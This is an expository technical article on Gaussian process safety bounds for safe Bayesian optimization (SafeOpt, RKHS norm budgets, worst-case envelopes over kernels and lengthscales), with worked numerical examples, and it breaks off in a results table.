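# Gaussian process safety bounds when the kernel and its hyperparameters are unknown

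## How a Gaussian process certifies an action as safe, and what the certificate assumes

Safe exploration means improving a system by experiment when some experiments could do damage. For example, an engineer tuning a flying robot's controller, or a physician looking for the best setting of a spinal stimulator, must avoid settings that cross a safety limit without knowing at the outset which ones do. Many methods for this problem model the unknown quantity with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over functions that gives a predicted mean and standard deviation at every input. These methods draw a band around the mean, wide enough to contain the true function with high probability, and permit only inputs where even the lower edge of the band satisfies the limit.

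The proof that the band is wide enough assumes that the user knows the kernel, which describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and a limit on how complex the true function is. Users rarely know either.

### Tuning a quadrotor without crashing it

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two gains in the position controller of a small commercial drone, one acting on the position error and the other on the velocity. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and they computed a single performance score from a cost summed over five seconds of flight. They classed gains as unsafe if the score fell below a threshold, since an unstable drone scores badly. The search covered 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to crash the drone.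 It started from the pair (−0.4, −0.4), with which the drone flew poorly but stably.

An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm fits a GP and tries the input where the upper edge of the band is highest. Here it would have started with gains of (0.1, 0.1), because the GP's uncertainty was greatest there, and those gains make the drone unstable. The safe algorithm found much better gains in 30 experiments, and performance never fell below the threshold.

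Performance and safety may need separate measures, because a controller with high gains can track its target well on average and still overshoot into a wall. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) therefore modelled each safety requirement as its own unknown function, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run, alongside performance. Below, $f$ is such a constraint function, $x$ is a setting, and $x$ is safe if $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$.

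### The predicted mean and standard deviation

Suppose the engineer has tried settings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and measured $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. With a prior mean of zero, the GP's posterior mean and variance at any setting $x$ are

$$\mu_N(x) = k_N(x)^\top (K_N + \lambda I)^{-1} y_N,$$

$$\sigma_N^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_N(x)^\top (K_N + \lambda I)^{-1} k_N(x).$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $K_N$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, and $k_N(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and each tried setting. The vector $y_N$ contains the measurements, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value $k(x,x)$ and falls as measurements accumulate at settings correlated with $x$.

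The second formula does not contain $y_N$. With the kernel held fixed, the standard deviation depends on where the engineer has measured but not on the measured values, so surprising results do not widen it.

A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $s^2$ sets how far the function typically deviates from zero. The lengthscale $\ell$ is the distance over which the function's values stay correlated, and a shorter lengthscale allows faster variation. These two quantities and the noise variance are the hyperparameters.

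The hyperparameters strongly affect the standard deviation. With $s = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a single measurement, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.2 from that measurement is 0.80 if the assumed lengthscale is 0.2, and 0.40 if it is 0.5.

### The RKHS norm as a complexity budget

The standard deviation alone does not limit what $f$ can do between measurements. The usual proof adds a limit on complexity, stated in the kernel's own terms. Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is roughly the set of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points. If $f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n k(x, x_n)$, its RKHS norm is

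$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\alpha^\top K \alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ lists the weights and $K$ holds the kernel values between the centres. Limits of such sums complete the space.

The norm bound $B$, the assumed upper limit on $\|f\|_k$, restricts both how large $f$ can be and how fast it can vary. A function of norm $B$ can never exceed $B\sqrt{k(x,x)}$ at $x$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the norm acts as a generalised energy that penalises high frequencies, so a function that varies quickly tends to have a larger norm than a slower one of similar height.

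However, a function's norm depends on the kernel. Consider a function that equals 2 at one setting and drops to 0 at a setting 0.2 away. With $s = 1$, the smallest norm such a function can have is 2.5 if the lengthscale is 0.2 and 5.2 if it is 0.5. A bound of $B = 3$ therefore allows the drop under the first kernel but not the second, so we can judge whether the bound is cautious only after fixing the kernel.

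### The bound

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, gave the bound in a form that a user can compute from the data at hand. If $\|f\|_k \le B$ for the same kernel that the GP uses, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|f(x) - \mu_N(x)| \le \beta_N\, \sigma_N(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } N,$$

with the multiplier

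$$\beta_N = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K_N + \bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \max\{1,\lambda\}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ | kernel, with its lengthscale and signal variance | the user |
| $B$ | limit on the RKHS norm of $f$ under $k$ | the user |
| $R$ | limit on the size of the noise (for Gaussian noise, its standard deviation) | the user |
| $\lambda$ | noise variance in the GP formulas, which need not match the true noise | the user |
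| $\delta$ | acceptable probability that the band fails | the user |
| $K_N$ | kernel values between the tried settings | computed |

The two terms of the multiplier correspond to two sources of error. Even with perfect measurements, the GP mean could differ from $f$ between the measured settings, by at most $B\sigma_N(x)$. Noise adds further error to the mean, which the square-root term bounds. The log-determinant grows as the engineer tries settings that differ from earlier ones, and this growth lets a single $\delta$ cover every setting and every round. The theorem also allows each setting to depend on earlier measurements, as a sequential search requires.

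A correction is necessary for anybody who wants to use the formula. The proof in the 2021 paper's supplement carries a factor $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ on the noise term that the printed theorem drops. The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues restores it:

$$\beta_N = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\log\det\!\left(\tfrac{\bar\lambda}{\lambda}K_N + \bar\lambda I\right) - 2\log\delta}.$$

The two versions agree at $\lambda = 1$. Below 1 the printed version is too small, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ the noise term has to be more than ten times as large. The omission matters in practice because real sensors often have noise variances well below 1.

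The computable form replaced a much wider bound. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) sets the squared multiplier to $2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the squared norm and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could yield about the function. At the first step with $\delta = 0.01$, the factor multiplying $\gamma_t$ already exceeds 29,000.

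By contrast, Fiedler and colleagues tested their 2021 formula on functions of norm 2, using the squared exponential kernel and 50 noisy measurements of each function. The multiplier was 4.20 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 4.88 for $\delta = 0.0001$, so making $\delta$ 1,000 times smaller widened the band by only about a sixth. The band contained the true function in all 10,000 repetitions for each of 50 functions. They used the printed formula with $\lambda = 0.5$. Restoring the missing factor would multiply the noise part by at least 1.4, but the multiplier would still be below 10.

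### Two meanings of "with high probability"

The guarantee above is frequentist. The function $f$ is fixed but unknown, only the noise is random, and the guarantee holds for every function within the budget. Robust control methods need this kind of worst-case guarantee because they design a controller that works for every model inside the band.

The alternative is to assume that $f$ is a random draw from the GP. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) makes this assumption for both the payoff and the constraint functions. Treating the functions as random in this Bayesian way removes the need for $B$. But the stated probability is then an average over functions drawn from the GP, so it is of little use for judging the safety of a particular robot if that robot's constraint function is an unusual draw.

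Neither assumption is always weaker than the other. With the common kernels on a continuous domain, a random draw from the GP has, with probability one, no finite norm in the matching RKHS, so the frequentist theorem excludes the functions that the Bayesian expects. On a finite grid such as the drone's 10,000 pairs of gains, every function has a finite norm under the common kernels, so $f$ automatically belongs to the RKHS and the only difficulty is the size of $B$. Both assumptions also need the right kernel, since a Bayesian with the wrong lengthscale averages over the wrong functions.

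### From the lower edge to a growing safe set

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses the confidence band to choose which settings to test. It needs a seed set of settings already known to be safe, because otherwise no first experiment would be allowed. Each round then runs as follows.

1. Compute the lower edge $\ell_N(x) = \mu_N(x) - \beta_N\sigma_N(x)$ and the upper edge $u_N(x) = \mu_N(x) + \beta_N\sigma_N(x)$.
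2. Form the safe set: all settings whose lower edge lies at or above the threshold $h$.
3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that might be the best one and those whose measurement might make new settings certifiable (the "expanders").
4. Run the experiment at whichever marked setting has the widest band, add the result to the data, and repeat.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this version in flight. To find expanders, they pretended that a measurement had landed at the upper edge of the confidence interval and checked whether any further setting would then qualify as safe. The original algorithm also used a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how steeply $f$ can change. It classified a setting $x'$ as safe if some setting $x$ in the current safe set satisfied $\ell_N(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is distance.

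The safe set therefore grows outward from the seed, as measurements near its border shrink the standard deviation just beyond it. It cannot jump across an unsafe region to better settings on the far side, so the theorem of Sui and colleagues guarantees only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every experiment is safe and the search comes close to the best setting reachable from the seed. The drone's threshold also had to be lower than the starting controller's own performance, because otherwise no neighbouring gains could have qualified.

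The original algorithm also intersects each new band with all earlier ones, so the band never widens and the safe set never shrinks. This does no harm as long as the band is valid, but otherwise a setting certified by mistake stays certified.

### How a wrong kernel certifies an unsafe action

In the earlier example with a single measurement, $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, suppose the measured value is 2, the threshold is 0, and the user sets $B = 3$. The noise term is left out for simplicity. At a distance of 0.2, a lengthscale of 0.2 gives a mean of 1.20 and a lower edge of 1.20 − 3 × 0.80, or about −1.2, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm does not try the setting. A lengthscale of 0.5 gives a mean of 1.83 and a lower edge of 1.83 − 3 × 0.40, or about 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm can try it.

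If the true function can drop from 2 to 0 within that distance, as the shorter lengthscale allows, the second certificate is worthless. The longer lengthscale extends the good result to more distant points and reduces the uncertainty about it. In the full formula, it also reduces the multiplier, because the measurements are more redundant under the model, which lowers the log-determinant.

Too small a $B$ also makes the confidence interval too narrow, because the multiplier contains $B$ directly. The two mistakes are nearly the same, since in both cases the norm of $f$ under the kernel in use exceeds $B$. A larger $B$ (at least 5.2 in the example above) can sometimes compensate for a lengthscale that is too long, but some functions that vary quickly have no finite norm under the smoother kernel, so no value of $B$ is large enough for them.

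A wrong kernel has little effect near the data, because the measurements largely determine the posterior mean there whichever kernel is used. It has more effect in the gaps between measurements and outside the region they cover, where predictions depend on the kernel. A safe exploration algorithm chooses its next experiment from these same areas.

In simulations, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a lengthscale of 0.2 and modelled them with 0.5. The band failed more often than $\delta$ allows on 2 of the 50 functions for $\delta = 0.1$, and on 13 for $\delta = 0.0001$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier had dropped from 4.20 to 3.88. With the lengthscales swapped, the band held every time. Modelling with too short a lengthscale was therefore safer in these simulations, but a shorter lengthscale can also raise the norm of a slowly varying function, so $B$ needs checking again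 after any change.

The same wrong lengthscale produced no excess failures on a different set of test functions, which were built in the standard way, as random sums of kernel copies. A simulation can therefore pass simply because it never generates the functions that would leave the band.

To test the effect of the assumed norm bound, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function of norm 10, with $\delta = 0.01$. No run made an unsafe experiment when SafeOpt was given the true norm, but 1,338 runs did when it was given a norm of 2.5, compared with the roughly 100 that the guarantee allows.

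Most people estimate the hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the measurements. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) warns that such estimates can be poor when data are few, as they always are early in a search. The theorem also assumes that the kernel is given, so its proof does not cover a kernel fitted to the same data. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) nevertheless describes fitting the hyperparameters by marginal likelihood and then holding them fixed while computing the error bounds. Many safe optimization studies instead fix the hyperparameters beforehand, but Stenger and colleagues add that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown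 objective. They cite one application whose users traced safety violations to misspecified hyperparameters.

### Coverage against conservatism

Coverage is the probability that the band contains the true function at all inputs at once. Conservatism is any width beyond what the band needs to achieve the required coverage.

Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend assuming large noise, a large signal variance and short lengthscales, and accepting more experiments in return. They followed this advice in setting their lengthscales to 0.05, on a range of 0.7 for each gain, though they set the multiplier by hand to 2. But a wider band has a lower bottom edge, and with a large enough $B$ no new setting qualifies as safe, so the search stops at the seed. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to derive a value for $B$ from realistic engineering knowledge, so they argue that users cannot tell what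 a conservative $B$ would be.

Wide bounds can also hurt performance outside SafeOpt. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) bases its safety guarantees for model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead with a learned model, on the same kind of uniform band. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared several bounds in a safe control benchmark with $\delta = 0.001$ as the amount of data grew. The controller's success rate depended on which bound set the safety margin, and was lowest with an older bound due to Abbasi-Yadkori.

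A shorter lengthscale or a larger budget improves coverage but reduces exploration. The user has to make this trade-off without seeing the coverage, because the band fails where nobody has measured yet. Researchers have proposed five ways to address this problem.

- The user can state a range of lengthscales or a list of kernels, and act only where the band of every candidate certifies safety.
- The user can place a hyperprior, a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, and derive the band from what the data leave plausible.
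- The algorithm can enlarge its model class over time, for instance by shortening the lengthscale on a schedule, until the class includes the true function.
- The algorithm can estimate the missing norm bound from the measurements.
- The user can give up the norm bound and base safety on a different assumption, such as a known limit on the slope of the function and on the size of the noise.

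## Taking the worst case over a stated range of lengthscales or a list of kernels

A user who doesn't know the right lengthscale may still be able to give a range that contains it, such as 0.2 to 0.5, or a short list of kernels, one of which fits the function. A worst-case algorithm then runs an experiment only if its bound certifies safety for every lengthscale in the range or every kernel on the list.

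The argument for this caution is that a particular robot has only one constraint function. If that function varies quickly, a certificate can be wrong for that robot even if it would have been right under most of the plausible kernels. Accepting an unsafe setting can also destroy the robot, while rejecting a safe one only loses some performance. Robust control requires a controller that works for every function inside the band, so it would be odd to then rely on a best guess for the kernel that produced the band.

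A best guess of the lengthscale can also be badly wrong when few measurements come from the part where the function changes quickly. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, plotted a function that is almost linear except for one bump. Their prior favoured short lengthscales, but most of the measurements came from the smooth part, and the posterior moved to lengthscales much longer than the true one. The resulting band missed the bump, even after averaging over the posterior. A worst-case method would have kept the short lengthscale in the calculation however smooth the measured part looked.

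### The envelope over a finite list

Suppose the user lists kernels $k_1,\dots,k_m$ with norm bounds $B_1,\dots,B_m$, and assumes that the true function $f$ satisfies $\|f\|_{k_j} \le B_j$ for at least one $j$. The user doesn't have to know which one.

For each entry, the algorithm fits a GP to the same measurements and computes the usual band at the same $\delta$:

$$C_i(x) = \big[\mu_i(x) - \beta_i\sigma_i(x),\ \mu_i(x) + \beta_i\sigma_i(x)\big].$$

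The envelope at $x$ is the union of these $m$ intervals. Entry $j$ satisfies the conditions of the theorem that Fiedler and colleagues proved in 2021, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ its band contains $f$ at every input and in every round. The envelope includes that band, so the envelope contains $f$ with at least the same probability. The algorithm can therefore certify a setting if

$$\min_{i}\ \big\{\mu_i(x) - \beta_i\sigma_i(x)\big\} \ge h.$$

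One kernel whose lower edge falls below the threshold is enough to rule the setting out.

Taking the envelope of the $m$ bands does not require dividing $\delta$ by $m$. That correction, familiar from multiple hypothesis testing, is necessary when the failure of any one band would be an error. Here only the failure of band $j$ matters, because the envelope includes band $j$ even if other bands miss the function. The user can therefore keep $\delta = 0.01$ for any number of kernels, including an infinite list.

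The algorithm chooses its experimental settings using all $m$ bands, so wrong kernels partly determine where the data for kernel $j$ come from. The theorem still applies because it allows for settings chosen this way.

If the user drops kernels partway through because they fit the data poorly, kernel $j$ might be among them, and the proof does not allow for that. The user may, however, discard any kernel whose bands from successive rounds fail to overlap at some input, without increasing the error probability. The proof already uses an event, of probability at least $1-\delta$, on which all the bands of kernel $j$ contain $f$. On that event the bands overlap at every input, so the rule keeps kernel $j$. Wide bands rarely fail to overlap, so the rule tends to remove long lengthscales and leave the short ones, which restrict exploration most.

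### Union or intersection

The earlier example had a single measurement of 2, unit signal variance, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $B = 3$ for both lengthscales. The bands at two distances from the measurement, again without the noise term, are as follows.

| | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthscale 0.2 | −1.19 to 3.59 | −2.70 to 3.24 |
| Lengthscale 0.5 | 0.64 to 3.01 | −0.64 to 3.51 |
| Union | −1.19 to 3.59 | −2.70 to 3.51 |
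| Intersection | 0.64 to 3.01 | −0.64 to 3.24 |

At a distance of 0.2, the envelope is the same as the band for the shorter lengthscale, and with a threshold of 0 the algorithm rejects the setting. At 0.4, the lower edge comes from one kernel and the upper edge from the other, so the envelope is wider than either band. SafeOpt also uses the upper edge, to choose its next experiment.

The intersection of the bands is much narrower and would certify the setting at a distance of 0.2. But it contains $f$ only if every band does, so the user must assume that $f$ fits all the kernels on the list. The user must also split the error probability among the bands, for instance by computing each at $\delta/m$, which widens each band only slightly.

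Intersecting the intervals requires the strong assumption that the function's norm is at most $B$ under every kernel in the list. Suppose a function equals 2 at the measured setting and −1 at a distance of 0.4. Its norm is at least about 2.4 with a lengthscale of 0.2 and 4.1 with a lengthscale of 0.5, so with $B = 3$ it can satisfy the bound under the first kernel but not the second. The value −1 is therefore in the union of the intervals at 0.4 but not in their intersection. A user who lists several kernels because they are unsure which is right has no grounds for intersecting.

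### Hyperparameters that do not need a list

Some hyperparameters are easy to handle this way. Multiplying a kernel by $s^2$ divides every function's norm by $s$, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the signal variance at 1 and absorb the scale into $B$. If a user states a range of signal variances with the same $B$ throughout, the largest one covers the whole range. The largest noise limit $R$ also covers its range, because noise that satisfies a small limit also satisfies a larger one. The noise variance $\lambda$ in the GP formulas doesn't have to match the true noise variance.

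Checking only the shortest or longest lengthscale in a range does not necessarily cover the others. In the earlier example, the function with a steep drop needed a larger norm under the longer lengthscale. A function that stays level, with the value 2 at two settings 0.2 apart, instead needs a larger norm under the shorter one, at least 2.23 for a lengthscale of 0.2 and at least 2.04 for 0.5. A shorter lengthscale reduces the norm needed for steep changes but increases the norm needed for level stretches, because it lowers the correlation between nearby settings and so makes agreement between them more of a coincidence.

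The statement "the lengthscale is between 0.2 and 0.5" is incomplete until the user also gives a norm bound. The functions with norm at most 3 under one of these lengthscales are not a subset of those with norm at most 3 under the other.

### Covering a continuous range with its shortest lengthscale

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved how much the norm can grow when the lengthscale shrinks. Bull was studying a search method that re-estimates its lengthscales as it goes, within fixed limits, and needed to carry a norm bound from one lengthscale to another. Let $\ell_i$ be the lengthscale along input $i$, and let $\ell_i' \le \ell_i$ be a shorter one. Any function with a finite norm under the longer lengthscales also has one under the shorter, and

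$$\|f\|_{\ell'}^2 \le \left(\prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\ell_i}{\ell_i'}\right)\|f\|_{\ell}^2.$$

The proof works with frequencies. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, the squared norm is

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \int \frac{|\hat f(\xi)|^2}{\hat k(\xi)}\,d\xi,$$

where $\hat f$ and $\hat k$ are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. A frequency is expensive if the kernel has little weight there. Shortening the lengthscale keeps the kernel's total weight the same but spreads it over a wider range of frequencies. In one dimension,

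$$\hat k_{\ell'}(\xi) = \frac{\ell'}{\ell}\,\hat k_{\ell}\!\left(\frac{\ell'}{\ell}\,\xi\right) \ge \frac{\ell'}{\ell}\,\hat k_{\ell}(\xi).$$

The inequality holds because the point on the left is closer to zero and Bull assumes that the weight never increases with frequency. At any frequency, the denominator in the integral is therefore at least $\ell'/\ell$ times its old value, so the squared norm grows by a factor of at most $\ell/\ell'$. Repeating this step for each input gives the product. The assumption holds for the squared exponential kernel and for the Matérn kernels, a rougher family whose smoothness is controlled by a parameter $\nu$.

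Suppose now that $f$ has norm at most $B$ under some unknown lengthscale between $\ell^L$ and $\ell^U$. Then a single GP with the shortest lengthscale covers every possibility, provided that the user raises the norm bound to

$$B' = B\sqrt{\prod_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\ell_i^U}{\ell_i^L}}.$$

The factor includes a square root because the lemma concerns the squared norm. If the lengthscale for every input ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, the factor is 1.58 in one dimension, 2.5 in two, and almost 98 in ten.

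This factor is easy to get wrong in either direction. Berkenkamp and colleagues quote the lemma correctly but multiply $B$ by the whole product, which is valid but wider than necessary. For example, if both lengthscales are halved in a two-dimensional problem, their rule multiplies $B$ by 4 when 2 would be enough. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) uses the square root of the product.

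### Whether a shorter lengthscale is safe without raising the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues made a stronger claim in their 2021 paper. They considered a true function from the space of a squared exponential kernel and a user who models it with the same kind of kernel but too short a lengthscale. According to their Proposition 4, the error bound then holds "without change". If so, the user could cover a range of lengthscales by taking the shortest one, without raising the norm bound $B$.

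The claim rests on their Proposition 3, which is correct. If every function in the true kernel's space also belongs to the model kernel's space, and no function's norm is larger there, the bound holds unchanged. But the textbook result they cite for Proposition 4 does not guarantee the second condition, because it lets the norm grow by a factor of up to $(\ell/\ell')^{d/2}$, which is greater than 1 whenever the two lengthscales differ.

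A single function is enough to show that the norm really can grow. Take the squared exponential kernel with unit signal variance and lengthscale 0.5, centred at zero:

$$f(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2(0.5)^2}\right).$$

Under its own kernel, the squared norm of $f$ is $k(0,0) = 1$. To find the squared norm under a shorter lengthscale $\ell'$, put the two Gaussian Fourier transforms into the integral above. The result is

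$$\|f\|_{\ell'}^2 = \frac{\ell^2}{\ell'\sqrt{2\ell^2 - \ell'^2}}.$$

With $\ell = 0.5$ and $\ell' = 0.2$, this is $0.25/(0.2\sqrt{0.46})$, or about 1.84, so the norm has risen from 1 to 1.36. A user who knew that $B = 1$ was right for a lengthscale of 0.5 and switched to 0.2 as a precaution, without changing $B$, would have too small a norm bound.

Although the integral covers the whole real line, the norm is no smaller on the bounded interval where the experiments take place. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2006), in *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, show that for squared exponential kernels, restricting a function to any set with a non-empty interior leaves its norm unchanged. They also show that the limit on the norm's growth is exact on such sets. In one dimension, the norms of some functions therefore grow by factors arbitrarily close to 1.58, and no smaller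 increase in $B$ will satisfy the theorem's condition for all of them.

The band with the old $B$ may still contain the function, because the norm condition is sufficient for coverage but not necessary. The band did hold when Fiedler and colleagues simulated this case, but that was not a demanding test. The shorter lengthscale could have raised the functions' norm from 2 to at most 3.16, and the allowance for noise had already brought the multiplier above 4. Using the shortest lengthscale with the old $B$ may well be adequate in many applications, but the cited argument does not prove it, and a user who wants the theorem's guarantee has to raise $B$.

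### Cheaper ways to cover the same range

The raised norm bound admits many functions that the user did not consider possible. With unit signal variance, the functions the user had in mind never exceed $B$, but the raised bound for the single GP in ten dimensions admits functions that reach almost $98B$.

Combining the envelope with Bull's lemma avoids most of this waste. If the range 0.2 to 0.5 is divided into five pieces with the same ratio between their ends, that ratio is 1.20. The shortest lengthscale in each piece then covers the whole piece if $B$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{1.20}$, an increase of about 10%. The envelope over the five resulting kernels covers every lengthscale in the range, with no correction to $\delta$. In the single-measurement example, at a distance of 0.2, the envelope runs from −1.42 to 3.82, while the single GP with lengthscale 0.2 and its norm bound raised by 58%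 gives −2.58 to 4.98.

A grid of lengthscales without this small increase would not be rigorous, because the true value could lie between two grid points.

Ziomek and colleagues use a list with equal ratios for a different purpose, finding a function's maximum efficiently. Their $i$-th candidate is the longest lengthscale multiplied by $e^{-i/d}$. If the envelope used this spacing, covering the gap between neighbouring candidates would require multiplying $B$ by $\sqrt{e}$, or about 1.65, in any number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, ten kernels would cover the range 0.2 to 0.5, and the user would multiply the norm bound by 1.65 instead of 98.

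Taking the worst case over a grid of lengthscales works well if one lengthscale applies to all inputs. If each of ten inputs has its own lengthscale, a grid with ten values per input contains ten billion kernels. The user would have to use a coarser grid and a larger $B$.

For Matérn kernels, the user can instead take the longest lengthscale. Bull shows that multiplying the lengthscales of a Matérn kernel by $t \ge 1$ raises the squared norm by at most a constant times $t^{2\nu}$, and comparing the Fourier transforms directly shows that the constant is 1. The norm therefore grows by a factor of at most $t^{\nu}$, compared with $t^{d/2}$ when the user shortens the lengthscales by the same ratio. In one dimension with $\nu = 3/2$, a ratio of 2.5 gives a factor of 3.95 for the longest lengthscale and 1.58 for the shortest. In ten dimensions, the factor is still 3.95 for the longest but rises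 to 98 for the shortest. Following the common advice to err towards short lengthscales can therefore require a much larger norm bound in high dimensions if the bound is to stay valid. The user can't take the longest lengthscale with the squared exponential kernel, because its longer lengthscales exclude some functions altogether.

### Lists that mix kernel families

The envelope also applies unchanged when a user is unsure which family of kernels to use, but it is worth checking first whether one kernel on the list can replace the others. *On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Zhang and Zhao, 2011) gives a full table of which function spaces contain which others for widely used kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs.

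If one space contains another, the Fourier formula gives the increase needed in $B$. The squared norm grows by at most the largest ratio between the two kernels' Fourier transforms. For a squared exponential kernel and a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and the same lengthscale, in one dimension, the largest ratio is 1.17, so the Matérn kernel covers everything that the squared exponential allows if the user raises $B$ by about 8%. The ratio has no upper limit in the other direction. A list containing these two kernels can therefore be reduced to the Matérn kernel alone with only a small increase in $B$, although the rougher kernel may give larger standard deviations.

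### Where the range comes from

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the true function fits at least one lengthscale in the range or kernel on the list. The width of the search domain is a natural starting point for the upper end of a lengthscale range, and Berkenkamp and colleagues begin there. The lower end is harder to choose. Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, require the user to supply both limits and advise a conservative lower limit when little is known. Ziomek and colleagues note that stopping their list at some shortest lengthscale would require a lower bound they were sure of, which they don't have.

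Wang and de Freitas give the example of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that has one bump with a lengthscale of 0.1 and another, twice as high, with a lengthscale of 0.01. A standard method that sampled the hyperparameters from their posterior had not converged after 60 evaluations, because its model gave the narrow bump very little probability. A user who had seen only the wide bump might think 0.05 a cautious lower limit for the lengthscale, and the envelope would then offer no protection against the narrow one.

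The user also cannot avoid the problem by choosing an extremely small limit. As the shortest lengthscale approaches zero, a measurement carries almost no information about any other setting. The lower edge at every untried setting then falls to $-B$ or below, so with a threshold of 0 the algorithm cannot certify any new setting. To explore at all, the user has to claim that the function has no feature narrower than some definite width. The measurements alone cannot establish this because, as Bull observes, a function can look simple in the data and still have a spike where nobody has measured.

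## Adding a margin for the difference between two kernels

The envelope requires the user to name every candidate kernel. Another worst-case method keeps one working kernel and widens its band by a margin. The user only has to state that the true kernel's values never differ from the working kernel's by more than some number $\epsilon$.

Fiedler and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in 2021 (Theorem 5). It even covers functions that have no finite norm under the working kernel, which increasing $B$ cannot do. But the bound as printed is so wide that it can only certify settings that the assumptions had already certified before the first experiment.

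### The terms of the bound

Let $k$ be the working kernel and $\tilde k$ the true one. The theorem assumes that $\|f\|_{\tilde k} \le B$ and that

$$|k(x,x') - \tilde k(x,x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $x$ and all $N$,

$$|f(x) - \mu_N(x)| \le \tilde\beta_N \sqrt{\sigma_N^2(x) + S_N^2(x)} + C_N(x)\,\|y_N\|.$$

The proof uses a second, hypothetical GP, fitted to the same measurements with the true kernel. The ordinary theorem gives a valid band for that GP, but the user can't compute that band. The proof therefore replaces each part of the band with a quantity computed from $k$, plus an allowance for the difference.

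The multiplier $\tilde\beta_N$ is the ordinary one with the noise variance raised from $\lambda$ to $\lambda + N\epsilon$. This change affects only the log-determinant, and the GP itself still uses $\lambda$. The increase is $N\epsilon$ because changing each entry of an $N \times N$ matrix by at most $\epsilon$ moves no eigenvalue by more than $N\epsilon$. The missing factor of $1/\sqrt\lambda$ on the noise term carries over to this theorem.

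The added variance $S_N^2$ allows for the possibility that the true kernel would have left more uncertainty at $x$:

$$S_N^2(x) = \epsilon + \sqrt N \epsilon\,\|w_N(x)\| + \big(\sqrt N\epsilon + \|k_N(x)\|\big)\,C_N(x).$$

Here $w_N(x) = (K_N+\lambda I)^{-1}k_N(x)$ lists the weights that the GP mean gives to the measurements.

The last term, $C_N(x)\|y_N\|$, is an offset that allows for the two GPs having different means. With $A = (K_N+\lambda I)^{-1}$,

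$$C_N(x) = \Big(\frac1\lambda + \|A\|\Big)\big(\|k_N(x)\| + \sqrt N\epsilon\big) + \|A\|\sqrt N\epsilon.$$

The main text of the paper has a minus sign in the last inverse, $(K_N-\lambda I)^{-1}$, but the proof in the supplement has the plus sign used here. Because the offset contains $\|y_N\|$, the width of this band depends on the measured values, unlike that of the ordinary band at a fixed kernel.

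The band keeps some width even where $\sigma_N(x) = 0$, because the true function may lie outside the working kernel's function space, which always contains the posterior mean. A posterior variance of zero means only that no uncertainty remains under the working model, which may be wrong.

### What happened in the simulation

Fiedler and colleagues also tried the robust bound in their simulation with mismatched lengthscales. The simulation had 50 functions of norm 2, with 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements for each function. The inputs were random points between −1 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They counted a failure whenever the band missed the function at any of 1,000 grid points. The GP used $B = 2$, $R = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

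The ordinary band had failed only when the model's lengthscale was too long (0.5, when the true one was 0.2). The full results for that case are as follows:

| $\delta$ | Failures allowed per function | Functions over the limit, of 50 | Ordinary multiplier | Average width of the robust band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 3.88 | 94.99 |
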